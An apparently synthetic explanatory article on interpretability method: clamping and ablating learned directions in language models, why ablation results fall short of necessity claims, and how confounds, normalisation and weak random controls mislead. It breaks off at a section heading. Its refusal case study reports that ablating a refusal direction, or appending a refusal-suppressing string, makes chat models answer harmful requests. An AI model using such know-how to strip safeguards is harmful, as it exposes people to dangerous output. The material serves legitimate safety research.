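# Clamping a Learned Direction in a Language Model: Changing a Behaviour and Showing That It Requires the Direction

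## What a clamp shows and what a necessity claim says

Clamping is a technique for studying how language models work internally. A researcher holds one number in the model's internal state at a fixed value while the model processes a prompt, then compares the resulting text with what the model writes without the clamp. The number is usually the state's position along a learned direction, a line through the space of possible states that researchers have estimated from data and linked to a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the experiment shows that this clamp changes the behaviour. It does not establish that the behaviour requires the direction, although researchers often conclude that it does. Even in a sound experiment, the clamp may have disturbed other things along with its target, the same information may survive elsewhere in the model, or the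 clamp may have pushed the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the standard type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

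- x̃ = x + Attn(x), where the attention component brings in information from earlier tokens
- x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃), where the MLP (multilayer perceptron) component transforms each token's vector separately

Because every layer adds to the same vector, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

A direction is a vector v of length one in this space. The coordinate of an activation h along v is the number v·h, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions. For example, the coordinate along one direction might be higher for more harmful requests.

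There are two common ways to estimate a direction. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier (typically a logistic regression) that predicts a label from recorded activations. Its weights, scaled to length one, give v. A good probe shows that a classifier can extract the label from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. The other, simpler way is to average the activations over each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other, which gives a difference-in-means vector. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and got one candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction. They kept the one that, on a further 32 prompts of each kind, best removed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They therefore chose the direction for the effect they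 later measured, though they measured it on separate prompts.

### Steering, ablation and clamping

Three operations on a direction recur throughout this literature:

- Steering: h becomes h + αv, for a fixed number α
- Ablation: h becomes h − (v·h)v
- Clamping: h becomes h + (c − v·h)v, for a fixed number c

Ablation is the clamp with c = 0. At the point of intervention, steering, clamping and ablation all leave the part of the activation at right angles to v (the orthogonal complement) unchanged. They differ in how far they move the activation along v. Steering moves every activation by the same α, while a clamp moves each activation h by c − v·h, which depends on where h started. After clamping, every activation has the same coordinate c along v.

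For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An ordinary prompt gives the activation (10, 5, 2), whose coordinate along v is 6 + 4 = 10. A target prompt, one that brings out the behaviour, gives (4, 12, 2), whose coordinate is 2.4 + 9.6 = 12.

| Operation | Ordinary prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 5, 2), coordinate 10 | (4, 12, 2), coordinate 12 |
| Steering, α = −10 | (4, −3, 2), coordinate 0 | (−2, 4, 2), coordinate 2 |
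| Ablation | (4, −3, 2), coordinate 0 | (−3.2, 2.4, 2), coordinate 0 |
| Clamp, c = 10 | (10, 5, 2), coordinate 10 | (2.8, 10.4, 2), coordinate 10 |

After steering, the activations for the two prompts still differ by 2 along v, so a later layer could still use this coordinate to distinguish the prompts. Ablation and the clamp both remove that difference.

Researchers also have to decide where in the model to intervene. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but ablate it at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) likewise takes a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projects it out at all 80 layers, because later layers could write the component back after an ablation at one layer. Ablating at every layer is a much larger intervention than the one-line formula suggests, since Arditi and colleagues show that it is equivalent to permanently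 editing the model's weights so that no component can write along v.

### Choosing the value of the clamp

Suppose the coordinate averages 10 on ordinary prompts and 12 on target prompts. Clamping it to the ordinary mean moves the average target prompt by 2 units, while zeroing it moves that prompt by 12. Both operations erase the difference between the two groups, but zeroing also moves the average ordinary prompt by 10 units, to a value that may lie outside the range the model normally produces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the outputs of model components.

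When a clamp uses a mean, its value depends on which prompts are averaged. The ordinary prompts give 10, and an even mixture of both groups gives 11. The target prompts give 12, so a clamp to 12 leaves the average target prompt's coordinate unchanged. The clamp can instead use the value from a different prompt, either one drawn at random (resample ablation) or one that matches the original except in the feature under study (counterfactual ablation). If the matched prompt has a coordinate of 9.5, the clamp uses c = 9.5 for this prompt and some other value for the next. A value from a matched prompt usually keeps the activation close to normal, but because it varies with the prompt, it can reintroduce some information about the prompt.

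Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters. Replacing a value can harm a model through deletion, which removes information about the prompt that later layers needed. It can also harm the model through spoofing, where the new value makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or clashes with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage comes from spoofing.

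Li and Janson use this to define optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that damages the model least. They tested it on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation in that experiment therefore came from something other than lost information. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the percentages may not hold for single directions, but the same reasoning applies. A researcher who reports only the result at c = 0 cannot tell how much of the drop comes from lost information.

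### Effect, sufficiency and necessity

Let Y = 1 when the behaviour occurs on a prompt and Y = 0 when it does not. An effect claim compares two averages over a set of prompts:

Pr([clamp](Y = 1)) ≠ Pr(Y = 1)

The square brackets mark an operation that somebody carries out. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, which is where a probe's accuracy belongs. The next is intervention, followed by counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. On their account, an intervention on a model's activations can show that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

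Sufficiency and necessity have standard definitions on the counterfactual rung, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out. Let X = 1 when what v carries is present. In the notation of *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), the probabilities of sufficiency (PS) and necessity (PN) are:

PS = Pr([X ← 1](Y = 1) | X = 0 and Y = 0)

PN = Pr([X ← 0](Y = 0) | X = 1 and Y = 1)

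The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases with neither X nor the behaviour in which supplying X would have produced the behaviour. Steering is the natural test for it. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases with both X and the behaviour in which the behaviour would not have occurred without X. Epidemiologists use PN to estimate how likely a patient would have been to stay healthy without some exposure. A high PS does not imply a high PN, because the behaviour may have other causes. A necessity claim about a direction v is the claim that the behaviour stops, or decreases by a stated amount, when what v carries is unavailable and everything else is unchanged.

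Two overall rates are not enough to fix PN. Take 100 prompts. X is present in 50 of them, and 40 of those 50 show the behaviour. Of the 50 prompts without X, 5 show it. Now set X to 0 everywhere, and suppose that 15 prompts still show the behaviour. Five of these are the prompts that never had X, so the other ten come from the group that did. If the ten all belong to the original 40, removing X stopped the behaviour in 30 cases out of 40, and PN is 0.75. But they could also be the ten prompts that had X and did not show the behaviour before. In that case the removal stopped the behaviour in all 40 and started it in ten new places, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl's general bounds give exactly this range. Their lower bound is

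(Pr(Y = 1) − Pr([X ← 0](Y = 1))) / Pr(X = 1 and Y = 1) = (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.40 = 0.75

and it becomes the true value if removing X never starts the behaviour, an assumption they call monotonicity.

In medicine, researchers often can't narrow that range further, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the exposure. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the clamp and see which answers changed, provided the weights are fixed and decoding is greedy, meaning the model always picks the most likely next token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compares its runs this way, using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose label differs between two conditions. These paired counts give more information about necessity than two percentages do.

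Joshi and colleagues still hold that an ablation falls short of a necessity claim, because the counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. Rerunning a deterministic program with the clamp gives exactly what the model would have written under that clamp. It doesn't establish that holding a coordinate at c amounts to "X ← 0", which means removing what v carries and nothing else. Tian and Pearl's framework includes a consistency condition that exposes one way this equivalence can fail: where X is already 0, setting it to 0 must change nothing. If X is absent from an ordinary prompt whose coordinate is 10, a clamp to 10 meets the condition, but a clamp to 0 moves the coordinate by 10 units and so cannot stand for the plain absence of X.

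Many papers define necessity by the result of an ablation. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary for subject–verb agreement if mean ablation brings the model's preference for the correct verb form close to zero. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measures necessity as the share of items that a probe no longer classifies correctly once the chosen features are removed, which concerns the probe's output more than the model's. Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal" based on ablating it on 100 harmful instructions and adding it on 100 harmless ones. These are all claims about the effect of an intervention. Calling them necessity claims does little harm as long as the definition is given with the term. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language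 Feature Transfer* (2026) does this by defining a feature set as necessary if suppressing it degrades reasoning, and warning explicitly that the term does not imply necessity in the counterfactual sense.

In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues scored 185 claims and found that 53.5% used language open to a stronger causal reading than the method supports. One recurring pattern they list is calling something "necessary" after an ablation. The percentage is uncertain because a language model did the main annotation under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The study also scored hedged claims as if they were unhedged, and it did not test whether any of the claims were false.

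### Three meanings of "requires"

Even a carefully worded necessity claim can be ambiguous about what the behaviour depends on. "The behaviour requires the direction" may mean that later layers take the coordinate v·h as an input and the output depends on it. It may mean that the behaviour depends on the information v carries, wherever the activations store it. Or it may mean that the behaviour depends on the concept the direction is named after, such as harmfulness or honesty.

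Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-number activation to show that ablating a coordinate can leave the information it carried intact. Let y be a label that can be 0 or 1, and let the activation hold it twice, h = (y, y). Suppose a probe uses the left-hand copy. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations reads y perfectly from the right-hand copy. If later layers use the left-hand copy, the behaviour collapses even though the activation still contains y. If they use the right-hand copy, the behaviour survives, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y. Jiang concludes that the ablation measures how fragile the model is to losing one coordinate, whereas a necessity test has to make y itself unavailable. A collapse is still good evidence that the coordinate matters, but it may matter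 for a reason unrelated to y. If the left-hand entry also held some other quantity, losing that quantity could have caused the whole drop.

Showing that a behaviour requires a direction does not show that it requires the concept the direction is named after, because the name depends on the prompts used to find the direction. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if the honest examples in a data set are also the formal ones, the same direction fits both labels and nothing in the data favours either. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four safety data sets and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The difference between the average activations for the two groups can include harmfulness and any other systematic difference between them, such as topic or phrasing. A clamp removes all of these together. To find out which one the behaviour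 depends on, a researcher has to extract the direction again from prompts in which they vary separately.

### What must hold before a clamp supports necessity

Five conditions must hold before evidence that clamping a direction changes a behaviour can show that the behaviour requires the direction. They are needed because incomplete removal of the direction can hide a real dependence, and side effects of the clamp can be mistaken for one.

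1. The operation removed the target. Jiang's refit check tests this by training a new probe on the ablated activations; if the new probe succeeds, the information is still there, and if it fails, a copy in some nonlinear form may still remain.
2. The operation disturbed little else. In one half of the experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers, so a researcher needs comparison operations to separate a specific effect from general disturbance.
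3. The researcher tested other routes and compensation. Later components can make up for part of what an ablation removed, which researchers call self-repair, and an intervention can switch on a pathway that ordinary prompts never use.
4. The direction is stable when researchers extract it again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction separately on two halves of the data and found a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.
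5. The model still works. If it writes incoherent text or fails unrelated tasks under the clamp, the loss of one behaviour is weak evidence about that behaviour in particular.

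## How a clamp disturbs correlated components: a worked example

Clamping v changes only the component of the activation along v, but a model's features are not all orthogonal to one another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions. Features therefore overlap, and projecting out any subspace destroys some information about other features. An example with two overlapping directions shows how this can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a behaviour requires a direction, and which controls would catch the mistake.

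### Two overlapping directions

Let a and b be unit vectors with a·b = 0.6, for example a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model adds a to the activation h when a request shows harmful intent, adds b when the request concerns weapons, and refuses whenever b·h exceeds 0.8. This model refuses because of the topic, whatever the intent. A museum visitor's harmless question about medieval crossbows gives h = b, so b·h = 1 and the model refuses.

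A researcher who believes that refusal requires harmful intent ablates a:

- Before the ablation, b·h = 1 and the model refuses.
- The coordinate along a is a·h = 0.6, all of which comes from the overlap with b.
- The ablation gives h − 0.6a = (0, 0.8).
- The reading is now b·(0, 0.8) = 0.64, and the model answers.

Ablating a did stop the refusal, so the effect claim is true, but the necessity claim is false because the model had refused a request that showed no harmful intent.

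A different clamp value would not fix this. Zero is already an ordinary value here, since a prompt with neither feature has a coordinate of 0 along a. The ablation fails Tian and Pearl's consistency condition because it moved the activation by 0.6 even though harmful intent was already absent.

The damage from the ablation depends on the overlap. If a·b = ρ, ablating a from h = b lowers the reading to 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.3 the reading is still 0.91 and the model still refuses. From about ρ = 0.45 upwards the model stops refusing, and the false claim appears.

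### Three controls on the same example

A control applies the same ablation to another direction. Giving a and b a third entry of 0 leaves room for three kinds:

- A random complement control uses a random direction at right angles to a. In this example it is also at right angles to b, as (0, 0, 1) is.
- A structured complement control uses a meaningful direction at right angles to a. Here that is what remains of b after subtracting its overlap with a, rescaled to length one: (b − 0.6a)/0.8.
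- A confound-removed direction is what remains of a after subtracting its overlap with b: (a − 0.6b)/0.8.

The table also includes a second model, for which the researcher's claim is true. It refuses when a·h exceeds 0.8, and the prompt is h = a.

| Ablated direction | Model reads b, prompt h = b | Model reads a, prompt h = a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0.64 | 0 |
| Random complement | 1 | 1 |
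| Structured complement | 0.36 | 1 |
| Confound-removed | 1 | 0.36 |

The random control leaves the reading at 1 in both columns, so a researcher who compares direction a only with random directions will accept the false claim as readily as the true one.

Ablating the structured complement stops the refusal in the left-hand column and lowers the reading further than ablating a did. This result is a good reason to doubt the claim about a, but does not refute it. Suppose a model refuses only when its components along a (harmful intent) and c, a second feature at right angles to a, add up to more than 1.5. For the prompt h = a + c, the sum is 2, and ablating either direction lowers it to 1. Refusal therefore requires both features, and ablating the structured complement c stops it even though the claim about a is true. This control can show that a is not the only direction that matters.

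Ablating the confound-removed direction gives different results in the two columns. In the left column, the reading stays at 1, so the effect of ablating a must have come from its overlap with b. In the right column, the reading falls to 0.36 and the model stops refusing, as the researcher's claim predicts.

This control can also lead a researcher to reject a true claim. In the right-hand column, the reading after the ablation is ρ², so at an overlap of 0.9 it would be 0.81 and the model would go on refusing. When two directions overlap that much, subtracting b leaves too little of a to ablate. The control also covers only the confounds the researcher thought of. If the estimate of b contains some of a, subtracting b removes part of the target.

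Researchers often ablate a neighbouring direction without first making it orthogonal to the target. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compares ablating two pain directions with ablating fear, negative emotion and a random direction. On Gemma 2 2B Instruct, ablating both pain directions made the model treat serious messages as jokes in 26 of 100 answers, and none of the three comparison ablations produced any such answers. This makes fear and negative emotion unlikely explanations for the effect of ablating the pain directions, because if a behaviour depended on b alone, ablating b would lower the reading to 0, while ablating a would lower it only to 0.64. If ablating fear or negative emotion had also produced such answers, the result would have been harder to interpret. In the right-hand column, ablating b lowers the reading to 0.64 and stops the refusal, although the model doesn't use b. The readings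 (0 after ablating a, 0.64 after ablating b) still distinguish the two directions, but a count of refusals does not.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran a similar set of controls on Qwen3.6-27B, with directions for 20 languages. Their average pairwise cosine is 0.50, so ablating one lowers a unit reading along another to about 0.75. Each prompt held a passage in one language and a table matching languages to letters, and the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. Mazaheri copied the residual stream at the last few tokens from a donor prompt in another language, which often made the model give the donor language's letter instead. Removing one direction at a time then showed how far those answers depended on it:

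| Direction removed at layer 39 | Fall in the rate of donor answers, in percentage points | Length removed from the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Donor language | 11.3 to 19.3 | 13.63 |
| Donor language, minus its overlap with the other 19 | 12.7 to 21.3 | 9.50 |
| Random, matched on length removed | −1.3 to 0.7 | 13.63 |
| Other languages, on average | −1.7 to 1.5 | 9.6 |

The ranges cover three ways of pairing prompts with donors. The components removed from the activation along the confound-removed direction and along the other languages' directions were almost the same length, but only removing the first changed the answers, so overlap with the other languages can't explain the effect. But at least half of the donor answers remained, so the direction carries only part of what the model used.

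### When the estimate itself mixes two features

The example so far assumes that the researcher knows the direction *a* exactly and that the model's directions overlap. A learned direction can mix two features even when their directions in the model are orthogonal, if the prompts used to estimate it differ in both features.

Let a and b be orthogonal unit vectors. On average, activations on the target prompts are higher than those on the ordinary prompts by 1 along a and by 0.75 along b. The difference in means is a + 0.75b, which has length √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25. Dividing by this length gives the learned direction, v = 0.8a + 0.6b. The researcher wrote the prompts to vary a, and names v after a.

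If the ordinary mean is zero, an average target prompt gives h = a + 0.75b. This equals 1.25v, so ablating v removes all of it. The reading along b falls from 0.75 to 0, and a behaviour that depends only on b disappears. The researcher then wrongly reports that the behaviour requires a.

Ablating a direction orthogonal to v cannot reveal this error on this prompt, because the activation lies entirely along v. The structured control would ablate 0.6a − 0.8b, but the activation's coordinate along that direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so this has as little effect as ablating a random direction. The confound-removed direction can reveal the error because it isn't orthogonal to v. Subtracting the part of v along b leaves 0.8a, which rescales to a. Ablating a leaves 0.75b in place, and the behaviour continues.

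On other prompts the same ablation produces unusual states. A prompt with only the second feature has activation h = 0.75b, whose coordinate along v is 0.45. Ablating v changes the activation to −0.36a + 0.48b. This reduces the reading along b by more than a third and introduces a negative amount of a, which was absent before.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how far a skewed data set can tilt a direction. For ten concepts, they drew two equally large sets of examples, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. A direction built from the skewed set (the concept's mean minus the average of all the class means) had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Steering with it scored 0.306 on a benchmark that rates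 concept, relevance and fluency, against 0.565 for the direction from the natural mix. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583. The experiment tested only steering, but ablating the skewed direction would also have removed mostly topic.

That repair needed topic labels, but Xenos and colleagues' own method does not. It finds directions along which the target concept's examples vary and the other concepts' examples do not, then keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions. It scored 0.543, and the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction. The method can remove only what the target shares with the other concepts in the data, so a confound found only in the target's examples would remain.

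A learned direction also depends on which tokens the activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared different sources of activations using the same steering procedure. Directions taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour succeeded in 47.6% of cases on average, while directions averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour succeeded in 19.8%. The last-token activations still reflected chat formatting, the user's question and the general content of the continuation. To remove these influences, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same final stretch of text without the target instruction or examples, which gave more reliable directions.

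Training a probe does not avoid the problem. If a concept's label is correlated with the feature a model uses for its main task, a probe can predict the label from that feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses the extreme case, in which the probe gives the concept's own features no weight. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the main-task features and leaves the concept untouched. One remedy is to keep training new probes and projecting out their directions until no probe can predict the label, but *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, warns that this may badly damage unrelated features because concept directions are often correlated.

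When there are several suspected confounds, subtracting their overlaps one by one can go wrong. Suppose a has an overlap of 0.6 with both b and c, and b·c = 0.5. The vector a − 0.6b − 0.6c has an overlap of −0.3 with b, because subtracting c took away some of b a second time. The correct coefficients are 0.4 and 0.4. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula,

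z = (I − P)v, rescaled to length one,

where P projects onto the whole subspace spanned by the confounding directions. Its set of confounds includes a direction for weekdays, which serves as a placebo.

An unchanged result after such cleaning is reassuring only if the directions overlapped enough for the cleaning to matter. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) removed ten directions linked to mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety from a direction for refusing political prompts. The overlap fell from about 7% to about 0%, and ablating the cleaned direction gave the same refusal rates as before at every layer of DeepSeek-R1. This rules out those ten directions as the explanation for the effect of ablation, but the experiment was very unlikely to show a difference, because removing an overlap with a cosine of 0.07 lowers a reading of 1 by only 0.005.

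### How normalisation spreads the change

Even a direction that overlaps with nothing else can alter the rest of the activation when a researcher removes it. Transformer layers usually normalise the residual stream before they read it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activation r by the root mean square of its d entries. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) writes it as

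N(r) = γ ⊙ r / √(‖r‖²/d + ε)

where γ is a learned scale for each entry, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant. The denominator depends on the whole activation, so removing one part changes the scale of every other part.

Suppose v holds 36% of the squared norm. An activation of length 10 then has a component of length 6 along v and one of length 8 at right angles to it. Ablation removes the first and leaves the second unchanged, so the activation's length falls to 8. The next normalisation divides by 8 instead of 10, which makes the remaining component 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 times as large as it would have been without ablation. In the crossbow example, ablating a also removed 36% of the squared norm. With a normaliser before the threshold, the reading after ablation would have been 0.8 instead of 0.64, and with a slightly lower threshold the model would still have refused.

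A direction that holds 5% of the squared norm gives a factor of only about 1.03, but even that can matter. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived its effect on the logit, the model's score for a candidate next token, in the simple case where the ablated component writes only to the final residual stream. If S and S′ are the normaliser's denominators before and after the ablation, and D is the change in what the component itself contributes, then

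change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose the original logit is 10 and the removed component contributed 1 to it, so D = −1. If S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1, because the normaliser offsets almost a fifth of the loss. If S/S′ = 1.25, the logit rises by 1.25, so removing a component that helped the right answer makes the model more confident in that answer.

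Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small model, using the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair they observed. These figures are for whole heads, and a single direction will often hold less of the norm. But *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes single entries so large that erasing one noticeably strengthens what later layers write for that token.

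Changing an activation's length can affect the text even when the length carries little information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that probes given only an activation's length performed close to chance on every concept they tested, while probes given only its direction did about as well as probes given both. But when they steered strongly and held the angle to the concept direction fixed, a modest increase in length made the model up to 1.8 times better at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

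Rescaling an ablated activation to its original length does not solve the problem, because the rescaling itself multiplies the remaining part by 1.25. Researchers can freeze the normalisation denominator at its value before the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda did to isolate the denominator's contribution. If freezing it restores the behaviour, normalisation caused the drop.

### Why right angles do not make features independent

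Random and structured complement controls both use directions orthogonal to v. The coordinates along v and an orthogonal direction can still vary together across prompts, and later layers can still use them jointly.

In the estimation example, a and b are orthogonal, but the average target prompt is high in both and the average ordinary prompt is high in neither. Over a set of prompts with covariance matrix M, the covariance between the coordinates along a and b is aᵀMb. The angle between a and b depends on aᵀb, which does not involve M, so orthogonal directions can have correlated coordinates. *CausalAdv* (2021) proves that for normally distributed representations, statistical independence corresponds to orthogonality weighted by M. For instance, suppose both coordinates have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Then the coordinates along the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have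 a correlation of 0.5, while those along (1, 0) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of 0.45, are uncorrelated.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves a more general lemma, that in three or more dimensions orthogonality gives no information about statistical dependence. Its proof uses activations spread evenly over a sphere. Normalisation also places activations roughly on a sphere, before the learned scale is applied. If an activation on a sphere of radius 1 has a coordinate of 0.8 along one direction, its coordinate along any direction at right angles can be at most 0.6, so each coordinate limits the others.

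Later layers can also combine orthogonal coordinates, as in the model that refuses only when a and c together exceed 1.5. Normalisation links all the coordinates even without such a rule. Xenos and colleagues note that orthogonal directions do not guarantee independent behaviours. Research on refusal uses a stricter test, representational independence, which checks whether ablating one direction changes another in later layers.

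### Why random directions are easy to beat

Researchers often use a random direction as their main control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models towards declining to answer, is typical. Its random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the learned one and produced no clear change, so it concludes that the effect comes from the learned direction's specific orientation.

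Such a result is likely in a high-dimensional space. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal expected values, so the vector's expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/d. In a residual stream with 5,120 entries, the typical cosine is about 0.014. Ablating a random direction from h = b would lower the reading from 1 to roughly 0.9998.

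Outperforming directions like these does not show that the learned direction is the only one that works. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with 960 alternatives to a direction that makes the model less likely to agree with users' mistakes. Alternatives nearly at right angles to that direction had 29% of its effect on average. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73%, although only 9% of their squared length lay along it. These results cover one behaviour at one layer, and the averages combine directions built in different ways, but they show that a direction can easily outperform random ones even when a quite different direction has most of the same effect.

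Random directions have a further disadvantage as controls for ablation, because there is little along them to remove. A random k-dimensional subspace holds about k/d of a d-dimensional activation's squared norm, while a learned one usually holds far more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance and random ones between 0.049% and 0.259% on average. The control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* matches the number of dimensions and the layers, but not the share of the activation removed. The paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore cannot distinguish the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses a lot.

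Matching the size of the change helps with this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many learned features. It adds randomly chosen features to the control until the control removes about as much length as the target set. But changes of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts. RMSNorm cancels most of a small change along the activation itself and passes on a small change at right angles to it, and later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it altered the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

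A random direction of matched length can also be too disruptive. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) notes that a random push may take the activation outside the region ordinary prompts occupy and harm next-token prediction for reasons unrelated to the feature under study. It adds a control using 20 other features from the same autoencoder, at the same positions and length. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) goes further by matching its random features to the target features on how often and how strongly they activate, so that ablating either set removes something the model uses about equally.

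A control can also resemble the target too closely. Luo and colleagues built one family of controls by taking the differences between paired examples, reversing the sign of each at random and averaging the results. This is meant to remove the concept and keep the rest of the method the same. But if all the differences were identical, any choice of signs would give the learned direction, its exact opposite or zero, apart from scale. In their data, a quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the learned direction. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the learned direction, which was enough to make the learned direction fail their preset threshold, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the test result, which requires no further runs of the model.

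## Refusal: from one necessary direction to several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) set a template that later studies follow. They found a direction that made a model refuse when added and stop refusing when ablated, and they called it both sufficient and necessary for refusal. Later work has found more directions that pass these tests, and refusals that continue after the original direction is ablated.

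### Two tests on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests and typically answered the 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction reduced refusals of the harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

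They scored each answer in two ways, by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a separate model to classify whether the answer was harmful. The two scores can disagree. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one ablated model generated an explanation that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Another generated a refusal and then gave the information.

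These results are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, since the same pattern appeared in all 13 models. The evidence that adding the direction is sufficient to cause refusal varies more between models. On the prompts used to choose the direction, adding it brought the average log-odds of a refusal opening to only 0.126 in Llama-3 70B, which is close to even odds, compared with 6.851 in Gemma 7B.

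The necessity claim also needs evidence that the ablation changed little else. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction whose ablation changed the model's next-token predictions too much, but they checked this only on harmless prompts, so they could have missed other changes on the harmful prompts that the claim concerns. In the largest model of each family, scores on three general benchmarks moved by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

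A further test used 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). The table gives the percentage of requests that the ablated models answered harmfully:

| Model | No system prompt | Default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 |
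| Qwen 7B | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | 78.0 |

With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B avoided harmful answers more than 95% of the time, even though the ablation kept it from writing anything along the direction. Some of these responses may have been evasive or useless rather than refusals, but most of the model's safe behaviour under its default settings did not require the direction. Arditi and colleagues' follow-up analysis suggests that the wording of the system prompt does not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

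Some of their evidence for the direction involves no clamp. In Qwen 1.8B, they took 128 harmful instructions and appended a string that stops the model from refusing. The activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. This shows that a prompt, and not only a clamp, can produce a state with little of the direction and no refusal. But the string also drew the model's attention away from the harmful part of the prompt, which could have stopped the refusals in some other way. The test also covered only one string and one model.

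Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal. The claim that the direction is necessary therefore applies at most to a coordinate, for harmful requests similar to those tested.

### Cones of directions that all work

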